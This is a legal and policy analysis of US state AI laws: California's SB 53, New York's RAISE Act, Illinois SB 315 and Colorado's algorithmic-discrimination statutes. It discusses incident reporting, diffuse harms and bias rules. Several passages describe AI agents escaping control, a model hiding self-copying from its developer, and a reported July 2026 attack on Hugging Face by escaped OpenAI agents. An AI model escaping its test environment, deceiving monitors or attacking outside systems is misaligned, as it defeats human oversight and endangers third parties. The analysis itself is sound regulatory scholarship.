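California, New York and Illinois require reports of the same four categories of critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), the definitions section of the RAISE Act, follows California's wording almost exactly, as does the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315.

| Category | Harm needed before a report is due | Example that qualifies |
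|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or copies them out | A death or bodily injury | Thieves use a stolen model to disable a clinic's equipment, and a patient is hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes to pass | Harm on the scale of the definition | A model helps an attacker release a pathogen that kills 200 people |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | A death or bodily injury | An escaped agent shuts down a traffic system, and a driver is injured |
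| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | A model hides its attempts to copy itself to an outside server |

Three of the categories require someone to have suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under any of the three laws. The state would learn of the theft only if the thieves later injured someone and the developer connected the injury to the theft. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

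The deception category is the only one that can warn the state before anyone is hurt, but it has two further conditions. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, which makes sense because developers would otherwise have to report their own successful tests. The deception must also be directed at the developer, so a model that deceives a user into sending money to a criminal does not qualify.

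Ordinary harm, even fatal harm, is usually not reportable. If the San Francisco company's model tells a man with chest pain to wait and he dies, the company does not have to tell the state, because nobody has stolen the model and it has not escaped or deceived its developer. Nor does the company have to report that a hiring tool wrongly rejected 40,000 applicants. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, by contrast, includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

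### Reporting deadlines in the three states

New York's deadline for reporting incidents was one of the main subjects of negotiation over the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul proposed California's 15-day deadline, with a report due only once an incident had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators insisted on 72 hours and on a duty to report that begins when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Illinois adopted the same approach.

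| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time runs from | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
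| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| First public summary due | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how many days it allows. Suppose a developer finds strong signs on 1 March that an escaped agent injured someone, and confirms the injury on 20 March. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), it must report by 4 March. In California, it could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March and so has until 4 April.

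The business groups that opposed SB 53 complained that even 15 days might not be enough to establish the facts. All three laws address this by letting a developer amend its report later. A short first report takes little work, since it needs only a date, a plain description and the reasons the event qualifies. In California, the developer also reports whether the model was in internal use.

The 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident has already happened and poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. LawAI points out that, except in cases of deception, this means someone must have suffered harm before the duty can apply. If an agent has escaped and is moving toward a hospital's network, these laws don't require the developer to warn the hospital or the police until the agent hurts somebody.

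New York's office must consider passing reports to the Attorney General, the only official who can seek penalties, but it does not have to pass them on. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives every report directly. The public can file reports in all three states, but the agencies may choose not to review them.

Each law also lets a developer meet the reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has recognized as equivalent or stricter. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of any report it files that way. California does not, so its emergency office could miss incidents if it recognized a federal system that did not share them.

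### The Hugging Face attack as a test

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental agents caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion of known damage, so it does not meet SB 53's reporting criteria for stolen models, catastrophic harm or loss of control. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

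Whether OpenAI had to report the attack depends on the deception category. The increased catastrophic risk would be fairly easy to show, since the agents had left a test environment and attacked an outside company. The exclusion for evaluations would not apply unless OpenAI had designed the test to elicit deception. But escaping through a security flaw is not necessarily deceptive. OpenAI probably had a duty to report if the agents hid their activity from its monitoring or disguised it as permitted work, but probably not if they only exploited the flaw.

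OpenAI would have been the first to make that judgment, using its own logs. The faster deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have changed the answer, because those states use the same definition. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, but it sets no standard for how quickly they must notice one.

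SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed one. Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit relies on older state laws and does not depend on whether OpenAI filed a report.

SB 53 would probably have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the state about the agents, even if it did not require the company to report the event. An unsupervised cyberattack is conduct the law lists, and a member of the safety staff could reasonably have believed that similar agents might attack a hospital. Any employee could also have reported a suspected breach of the company's framework.

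Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report incident figures to the legislature and the governor. The report must combine and anonymize the incidents the office has reviewed, and it may not reveal trade secrets or endanger a developer's cybersecurity. If developers filed only one or two reports in 2026, the office may be able to publish little more than that number.

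## Harms that are large in total but never form one incident

The Hugging Face attack was a single event that caused little measurable damage. Diffuse harm, by contrast, is large in total, but each person loses little or the losses come from many separate events. The single-incident clause in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes much of this harm, and the rest of the definition often does too.

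### Four invented cases

The four cases in the table are invented, and each involves a model made by a large frontier developer. SB 53 defines a risk rather than an event, so the last column shows whether a developer that foresaw the event would have to treat it as a catastrophic risk.

| Invented harm | Covered developer | Number | Kind of damage | Single incident | Listed conduct | Catastrophic risk |
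|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone attacks a power grid, and 60 people die | Yes | Yes | Yes, death | Yes | Yes, cyberattack | Yes |
| A chatbot encourages suicide in 200 separate conversations, and 200 people die | Yes | Only if added together | Yes, death | No | No | No |
| A model acting alone defrauds 300,000 people of $4,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total | Yes | Only if added together | Yes, lost money | Disputed | Probably, theft by false pretense | Disputed |
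| A hiring tool wrongly rejects 100,000 qualified applicants | Yes | No figure for rejections | No | No | No | No |

The harm must arise from a single incident, but the deaths can occur in different places and at different times. The grid attack would qualify even if the victims were patients who died in 20 hospitals over a week.

The chatbot case fails two tests. Each conversation is a separate event with a different person, and encouraging suicide, which California punishes as a crime separate from murder, is not listed conduct. If one faulty update had made the chatbot more dangerous overnight, the Attorney General could argue that the update was the single incident, but there would still be no listed conduct. A lawyer might argue that a chatbot that ignores its safety instructions has evaded its developer's control, but a court would probably reject that reading, since almost every malfunction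 would then count as evading control.

The hiring tool meets only the test for the developer, as did the smaller example of 40,000 rejected applicants. Even if each rejected applicant lost $15,000 in pay before finding other work, for a total of $1.5 billion, the result would be the same, because courts generally do not treat the hope of being hired as property.

### Is one fraud campaign one incident?

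The fraud is the hard case because most of the definition fits it. Money that victims send to a swindler counts as lost property. SB 53 names theft by false pretense, which means using a lie to persuade an owner to hand over property. A model does this if it invents an investment fund and talks people into putting money in it.

The model must also act without meaningful human supervision. Fraud is therefore not listed conduct if gang members choose the victims and approve the messages, but it probably is if they only start the program and collect the money.

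The remaining question is whether one campaign against 300,000 people is a single incident. The July 2025 draft would have covered the campaign as a "scheme, or course of conduct", according to the summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Legislators dropped those words, and California courts usually take such a deletion as strong evidence that the final law does not include what the legislature removed.

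The developer could also point to California's grand theft statute, which since 2023 has let prosecutors add up separate thefts, even from different victims, if one intention, one impulse and one plan lay behind them. Legislators therefore knew how to write a rule for adding up separate acts, and they did not include one in SB 53.

The Attorney General could reasonably reply that the launch of the fraud program was the incident and that the 300,000 losses arose from it. The victims of the grid attack can die at different times and places, so many victims do not by themselves mean many incidents. In insurance disputes, many American courts similarly count occurrences by their cause. The act also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

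The history of the deletion is also less clear than the developer would claim. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the bill's main changes but did not mention dropping "scheme, or course of conduct". The committee also still described the dollar threshold in the July draft's words, so legislators who relied on the analysis may not have noticed the change.

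The developer probably has the better argument. A court that treated the whole campaign as one incident would restore most of what the legislature took out, and a general instruction to read an act liberally rarely justifies that. The result is odd, though, because SB 53 would almost certainly cover the same total loss if a model broke into a payment company one night and moved $4,000 out of each of 300,000 accounts.

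Until a court decides how to read "incident", developers will use their own interpretation. SB 53's ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that left fraud out of its risk assessment because it read "incident" narrowly could probably rely on that exemption.

### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), an annual count of complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, was the first to count AI-related losses separately. It listed 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That total is about 5 percent of the $17.7 billion that Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*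 gives for all cyber-enabled fraud in 2025.

Investment scams made up most of the AI-related total, at $632 million. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that business email fraud, including fake messages and cloned voices of executives, accounted for more than $30 million, and calls using the cloned voice of a relative in distress for more than $5 million.

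The FBI warned that the AI figures may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". Victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote to them. But the figure could also include losses that AI did not cause. A victim may mention AI because the scammer advertised a nonexistent AI trading program, even if the scammer did not use AI.

iTnews compares the $632 million with the $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams and infers that most victims fail to recognize AI's role. The comparison does not support that conclusion, because many of the other scams may not have used AI at all. The FBI says that mainly organized groups in Southeast Asia run the cryptocurrency scams that make up most of the category, using trafficked people as forced labor. Investment fraud rose 89 percent in two years, but the FBI had no separate AI figure for the earlier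 years, so nobody can use its data to work out how much of the rise came from AI.

Estimates of total fraud losses vary even more. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) put reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and gave estimates of more than $500 billion a year, over 30 times as much. With that much uncertainty, any figure for AI's share of the true total is a guess.

The evidence therefore shows that criminals use AI in fraud, but not how much AI has added to people's losses. The evidence about frontier developers is weaker still, because the published totals do not identify the models involved, and a criminal can clone a voice with a small specialized tool that SB 53 does not cover.

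The documented losses would not meet the harm threshold even without the single-incident clause. If one developer's model had caused every AI-related loss reported to the FBI in 2025, and the law had counted them as one incident, the total would have been $107 million short of $1 billion. The hypothetical fraud in the table is larger than that total.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The evidence on chatbots and suicide consists largely of conversation logs and lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts for years and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The state lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on users came later.

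OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people in a week. The estimate covers users who showed signs of distress, not users whom ChatGPT harmed, and talking to it may have made some of them safer.

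In an individual case, a chat log can show what the chatbot wrote and when, which is better evidence than most product lawsuits have. A court still has to decide whether the person would have died anyway. Across the population, the share of suicides attributable to AI is unknown. Nobody has published a comparison of similar people who did and did not use a chatbot in a way that could separate the chatbot's effect from the distress that led users to it.

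### Measured bias in hiring

Researchers can measure bias in hiring more precisely, because they can change one detail of a résumé while keeping the rest the same. In a 2025 paper in PNAS Nexus, Jiafu An and colleagues had five language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men than to comparable white men. They estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

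A small gap can affect many people. If a tool screened five million applicants from a disadvantaged group and lowered each one's chance of an offer by two percentage points, about 100,000 of them would lose an offer, as many as in the invented case.

These experiments varied only the name, so the model's contribution to the effect is clear. Its contribution in real hiring is much less certain, because an employer may use a model's score as one factor among several, or ignore it. The direction of the bias also depends on the system. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three models that match résumés to job descriptions, and the models favored men's names far more often than women's.

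Evidence from court cases will take longer to arrive. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed an age-discrimination claim against Workday, which makes hiring software, to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants over 40. Workday told the court that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. The decision did not establish how many of those rejections involved bias, or whether a model caused any of them.

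### Adding up losses over time

The simplest change to SB 53 would be to restore the words "scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators could also allow related losses within a set period, such as a year, to be added together. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already allows this for some offenses with a $5,000 minimum loss. Federal prosecutors can reach that minimum by adding the losses from a related course of conduct against several computers over one year.

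Critics can object that such terms are vague. A developer would need to know whether two fraud gangs using the same model belonged to one course of conduct, and whether a new version of the model restarted the count. Luskin already expects SB 53's definitions to lead to endless litigation, and a new term would add to it. But "scheme" has a long history in fraud law, and a time limit is easy to apply. The objection is weaker for fraud than for the other diffuse harms, because the thefts share a plan.

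The larger drawback is that adding up losses would bring few more harms under the law. It would cover the hypothetical fraud case, but not the chatbot deaths, which involved no listed conduct, or the hiring case, which involved no covered kind of damage. By the FBI's figures, a law that added up losses but kept the $1 billion threshold would also have covered none of the AI-related fraud reported in 2025.

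### Counting people instead of damage

Another approach, used in data-breach laws, is to count the people an event affects, whatever each of them lost. A company that must notify more than 500 California residents of a single breach must also send a copy of the notice to the state Attorney General. Under the federal health-privacy rules, a hospital that exposes the records of 500 or more patients must tell the government within 60 days. It can report smaller breaches once a year.

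Neither rule requires proof that a criminal used the data, so the company cannot delay by arguing that nobody has been harmed yet. A similar rule for AI might require a developer to report any serious defect that affected more than a set number of users. The hiring tool would qualify because the company would only have to count the applicants the tool scored while the defect existed, without working out who would otherwise have got a job.

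A count of people does not measure how badly each was hurt. A defect that misspells a million names would rank above one that kills ten people, unless the law also defined "serious". Data-breach law avoids much of this problem by listing the kinds of data it covers, such as Social Security numbers and medical records. An AI law would need a comparable list of defects, and drafters would have to decide whether to include bias.

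Breach laws also start from one event. California's rule applies to residents affected by "a single breach", much as SB 53 applies to a single incident. This works for a stolen database, which a company can usually trace to one intrusion, but it would work less well for a chatbot that gives bad advice at a low rate for years.

### A lower tier of duties

Legislators could keep the catastrophe threshold for frameworks and audits but add lighter duties for smaller harms. For example, five deaths or $50 million in losses linked to one model in a year might require a report and an investigation, but no change to the model.

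Product safety law has a close precedent. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer must report to a federal commission when it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The factors include the pattern of the defect, the number of products sold and the severity of the risk, so many small dangers can together justify a recall. A separate rule requires a report when at least three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product model end in a settlement or a judgment for the victims within a two-year period. A similar rule for chatbots would set the threshold at three cases, compared with more than 50 casualties under SB 53, and would leave causation to the courts and the settling parties.

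Drug safety law goes further by requiring reports before anyone has established causation. A drug company must report serious and unexpected reactions to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days. The definition of a reaction includes any harmful event associated with the drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". The agency then looks for reactions that appear more often with one drug than with others.

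Governor Newsom's expert group recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users to build up evidence about AI harms, in a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. SB 53 has both channels, but only for critical safety incidents, so neither will build up evidence about diffuse harm.

The most practical objection to reporting these harms is volume. The Food and Drug Administration receives about two million reports a year on all drugs, while OpenAI's estimate implies that more than a million users show signs of suicidal planning in one week. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every incident report a developer submits. If each case produced a report, the few reports about weapons or escaped models would be very hard to find. The office could avoid this by asking for quarterly counts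 and individual reports only for deaths, since for most diffuse harms the trend matters more than any single conversation.

Showing causation is harder. Reports work best for harms that are otherwise rare, because even a few cases look unusual, and work poorly for common ones. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which many older patients have anyway, so individual reports could not show whether the drug was to blame. Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a randomized trial found about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. One later study estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

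Fraud, suicide and job rejections are also common without AI. Even many complaints will therefore rarely show what share of them a model caused, and a company could easily contest a legal duty that depended on that share. Developers could produce much better evidence, because they often release a change to some users before others and could compare how often the two groups' conversations show signs of fraud or self-harm. Existing frontier laws do not require them to make or publish this comparison, and outsiders don't have the data to make it.

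## Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and its replacement

Colorado's SB 24-205 would have required companies to look for algorithmic discrimination, a diffuse harm, in the AI systems they made or used for consequential decisions. The 2024 law never took effect. Legislators postponed it, xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189. The new law requires companies to explain automated decisions but does not expressly require them to test those decisions for bias.

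### What SB 24-205 required

The law applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning any system that made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. Mondaq's *Understanding The Colorado AI Act* lists the areas covered as education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped someone make the decision and could change the result. The law would therefore have covered a landlord who looked at a program's score for each prospective tenant, even if he made the final choice himself.

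SB 24-205 defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavored people because of age, disability, race, sex or another protected trait. A tool that marks down anyone over 50 is an example of differential treatment. Differential impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than others without a good reason. For example, a tool that marks down applicants who have been out of work for a year will reject many women who left jobs to raise children, and the employer may have to show that the employment gap matters for the job. Because the definition covered only unlawful discrimination, SB 24-205 relied on existing discrimination law and did not forbid new kinds of unequal treatment.

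Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, however few people it affected, and had to document their systems for customers. Deployers, the businesses that used the systems, had the same duty of care. They also had to run a risk management program and complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days of any major modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose and data, analyze the risk of discrimination, and explain how the deployer would reduce it. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the Attorney General.

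A company that followed these steps gained a presumption that it had used reasonable care, so testing for bias improved its legal position.

Only the Attorney General could enforce the law. Colorado's consumer protection statute allows fines of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected consumer separately. If a tool had unlawfully rejected 40,000 applicants because its developer took no care, the theoretical maximum fine would have been $800 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. A court would be very unlikely to impose a fine close to that, but the maximum grew with the number of people affected, which happens under SB 53 only if the state can show separate violations.

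### Two delays

Governor Polis signed SB 24-205 despite reservations and urged legislators to revise it before its start date of 1 February 2026. They could not agree on a revision in 2025, and that August they passed SB 25B-004, which moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to Braidwood (2026), a guide by the head of an AI compliance company. The replacement law then set a new date of 1 January 2027.

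Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the original "pretty aggressive" and said he was perhaps "a little bit ahead" of his time (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). By then the 2024 law was also in litigation in federal court.

### The constitutional challenge

xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser on 9 April 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the court docket, lists six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause.

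JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes the free speech argument, which treats building a model as expression. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* quotes the complaint's claim that the law would force xAI to "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on racial justice. The argument is weak for a program that scores mortgage applications, since a lender cannot defend a discriminatory refusal by calling its score an opinion, but it is stronger for a general chatbot. SB 24-205 exempted chatbots that answer questions only if their makers had a policy against generating discriminatory or harmful content, so xAI could reasonably object that the state was using the exemption to influence what Grok wrote.

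The equal protection argument concerns an exception in the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination. The definition excluded the use of a system to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that, by making this exception, Colorado had approved discrimination in favor of some groups.

The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, the first time it had intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The judge allowed it to intervene the same day, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to intervene in equal protection cases that it certifies as important. In its press release, the Justice Department objected to the exception for diversity. In its complaint, it argued that the whole law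 was race-conscious, because deployers would have to monitor results for disparities and would then adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared.

Legislators could have met the narrower objection by deleting the exception. The broader objection would also apply to federal employment law, which has treated unjustified disparate impact as discrimination since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Employers therefore already have reason to monitor their results by group.

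Avoiding disparate impact can conflict with the ban on intentional discrimination, as the Supreme Court recognized in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It held that a city could not throw out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern of the results unless it had strong evidence that using them would make it liable for disparate impact. But monitoring a tool for disparate impact does not force a company to adjust scores by race or sex. For example, an employer that finds its tool rejecting too many women can stop penalizing employment gaps for all applicants.

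### What the court order blocks

No judge has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused the case at a joint request that Weiser had agreed to. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes Weiser as already skeptical of the law.

The order, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces, bars Weiser from beginning enforcement or investigations for violations of SB 24-205 or its replacement that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the final adoption of the state's rules.

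Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) describes the order as a delay in enforcement, but the order also permanently shields companies from enforcement over some violations. If an employer ignored the new law throughout January 2027 and the judge rejected xAI's request on 1 March, the Attorney General could act on violations after 15 March but never, under this order, on those from January. The protection applies to every company, not only xAI. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) describes this correctly and adds that the order does not invalidate the statute.

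According to Moore & Van Allen, Colorado adopted its final rules in late November 2026, which would put xAI's deadline in the second half of December. If xAI never files, the 14 days will never start, and the state would probably have to ask the court to lift the order. xAI would also need new arguments for much of its case. SB 26-189 does not define algorithmic discrimination, so the exception for diversity is gone. The new law exempts a chatbot, whatever it writes about race, if its maker does not offer it for consequential decisions and forbids users to rely on it for them.

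### What the replacement kept and removed

SB 26-189 was introduced on 1 May 2026, and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. A bipartisan committee had recommended the changes. The table compares the original law with the enacted text of its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
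|---|---|---|
| Role of the system | Helps with the decision and could change the result | More than a trivial factor, and affects the result |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Risk management program | Yes, for deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | At least once a year | None |
| Report of discrimination to the Attorney General | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes |
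| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons and the system's contribution | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Contracts that shift liability for discrimination | No rule | Void |

The replacement statute itself weakened the right to an explanation. SB 24-205 required disclosure of the main reasons for an adverse decision, but the new text requires only a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it. An employer could arguably comply with two sentences, one rejecting the applicant and one disclosing that a ranking tool had influenced the choice.

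The Attorney General's rules may restore much of what the statute dropped. *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the October 2026 draft required a rejection notice to give the principal reasons, any score the tool produced and the data behind it. The US Chamber of Commerce objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that several provisions went beyond the statute. The state has a good answer on explanations, because the act tells the Attorney General to clarify these disclosures and allows him to set standards for describing a system's role.

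The rules on human review have also changed. The reviewer must have authority to overrule the decision and look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. But the employer has to offer the review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. Large automated systems produce the most rejections, and an employer that rejects 5,000 people for one job may argue that it cannot afford 5,000 reviews.

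### Gutted or refined?

*The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026), published on the legal site Mondaq, describes the change as a retreat from "do not let your model discriminate" to a request to explain. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) likewise calls the new framework "decidedly narrower". Another comparison on Mondaq (2026) argues that the replacement is "far from gutting" the original protections, because its scope and liability rules may lead companies to voluntarily adopt the measures the legislature removed.

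The argument that the replacement gutted SB 24-205 is that explanations given to individuals can't show differences between groups. Suppose a tool passes 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women with similar qualifications. Every rejected woman receives an accurate letter stating her score and the cutoff, such as 61 and 65. None of the letters shows the ten-point gap in pass rates, because it appears only in the overall results. SB 24-205 required impact assessments to expose such gaps.

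The defenders point first to the new law's scope. It drops the old exemptions for banks and credit unions and has no exemption for small businesses, whereas SB 24-205 spared many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the heavier duties.

Mondaq adds that the new test for a system's role in a decision is probably easier to meet, since the output need only be "non-de minimis". That overlooks a second requirement, that the output actually affect the outcome. Under the old law, it was enough that the output could have affected it. The state's rules reduce this difference. Under the adopted version, a tool may count if the decision-maker reviews its output or uses it to narrow the field, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026).

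Some of the new exclusions are large. The act treats most insurers as compliant if they fall under a separate insurance statute, and exempts hospitals and other entities under the federal health-privacy law from most duties outside employment. It does not cover fraud prevention. The act covers public benefits, but Colorado's Department of Law believes it does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of fraud. A Colorado state agency that did the same would probably be exempt both as a government body and because the system was used for fraud prevention.

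The defenders' better argument is that the liability rules in SB 26-189 give software vendors a financial reason to test their products. The law confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under state discrimination law for a decision that a system influenced, divides the fault between them, and voids contracts that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. Vendors often use such contracts to pass the risk to their customers.

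But the same rule can discourage testing. If a company tests its tool and finds a gap, anyone who sues can use the result as evidence. SB 24-205 gave companies that complied a presumption of reasonable care. Compliance with the new act is no defense to a discrimination claim, so a cautious lawyer might now advise a client not to test.

Enforcement is also likely to be light. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030, the Attorney General must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Weiser's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind later decisions. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months before the duties began, while consumer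 groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pressed for stronger rules.

The replacement removed most of what the original law did to prevent discrimination. Its rules for telling people that a machine influenced a decision about them are about as strong as the original's, and it covers more lenders and small employers.

Both versions leave frontier developers mostly unaffected. If a recruitment company builds a ranking tool on a general-purpose model, SB 26-189 places duties on that company and on the employers that use the tool. The maker of the underlying model has duties only if it offered the model for hiring decisions. National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) accordingly treats Colorado's act as separate from the frontier safety laws and from state laws on chatbots and deepfakes. Colorado regulates chatbots in another 2026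 statute, which, like SB 26-189, sets no minimum number of deaths. That statute requires operators to have protocols for users at risk of suicide, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

### Related laws in other states

California legislators have tried repeatedly to pass a statute on automated decisions. AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required impact assessments and banned the use of discriminatory tools. Amendments in August 2024 narrowed it to employment, and it died without a final Senate vote. Her next bill, AB 1018, passed the Assembly in June 2025 and stalled in the Senate that September.

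Newsom vetoed a related bill, SB 7, in October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. SB 7 would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. The bill covered only the kind of critical decision that he had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring, but he objected that it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools.

California's rules on automated decisions come from two agencies. Since October 2025, regulations by the state's Civil Rights Council have made clear that an employer breaks state discrimination law if its automated system discriminates. A worker can sue, and evidence of whether the employer tested for bias is relevant to the case. Rules under the state's privacy law add notices and opt-out rights from 1 January 2027, the same day Colorado's act takes effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

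The privacy rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, according to Legal 500. They don't apply to a ranking tool if the recruiter using it understands the ranking, considers other evidence and can overrule it. In Colorado, human review does not exempt the tool if the ranking still influences the result, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026).

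Illinois has the clearest ban on algorithmic discrimination. HB 3773, in force since January 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act to forbid employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The law requires employers to give notice and forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Illinois also has a law on catastrophic risk, but neither law refers to the other.

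Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly independent bias audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so in the earlier example the figure for women would be 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. The law sets no passing mark, and it covers race, ethnicity and sex but not age or disability. In a 2024 study by researchers at Cornell and other institutions, student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest had broken the law, because it lets employers decide whether their tool plays a large enough part in hiring decisions to be covered.

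Virginia's legislature passed a bill much like SB 24-205, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025 because he thought that it would drive away jobs and that existing laws already covered discrimination. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent, so the law would not cover the tool that penalizes gaps in employment unless someone had chosen that penalty in order to exclude women.

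Connecticut's SB 5 of 2026, known as the CART Act, requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), the act's first duties take effect on 1 October 2026. Barnes & Thornburg include Connecticut among the states with rules on automated employment decisions. The layoff duty alone does not combine the two kinds of law in one statute, since SB 5 would also need to require frontier developers to manage or report catastrophic risk.

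### What a rejected applicant can use

Suppose an employer in Denver uses a tool to rank job applicants and rejects a 58-year-old woman in March 2027. The employer should already have posted a notice that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days, it must describe the decision to her, explain the tool's role, and tell her about her rights. She can then ask for the tool's name, its developer, and the types and sources of the data the tool used.

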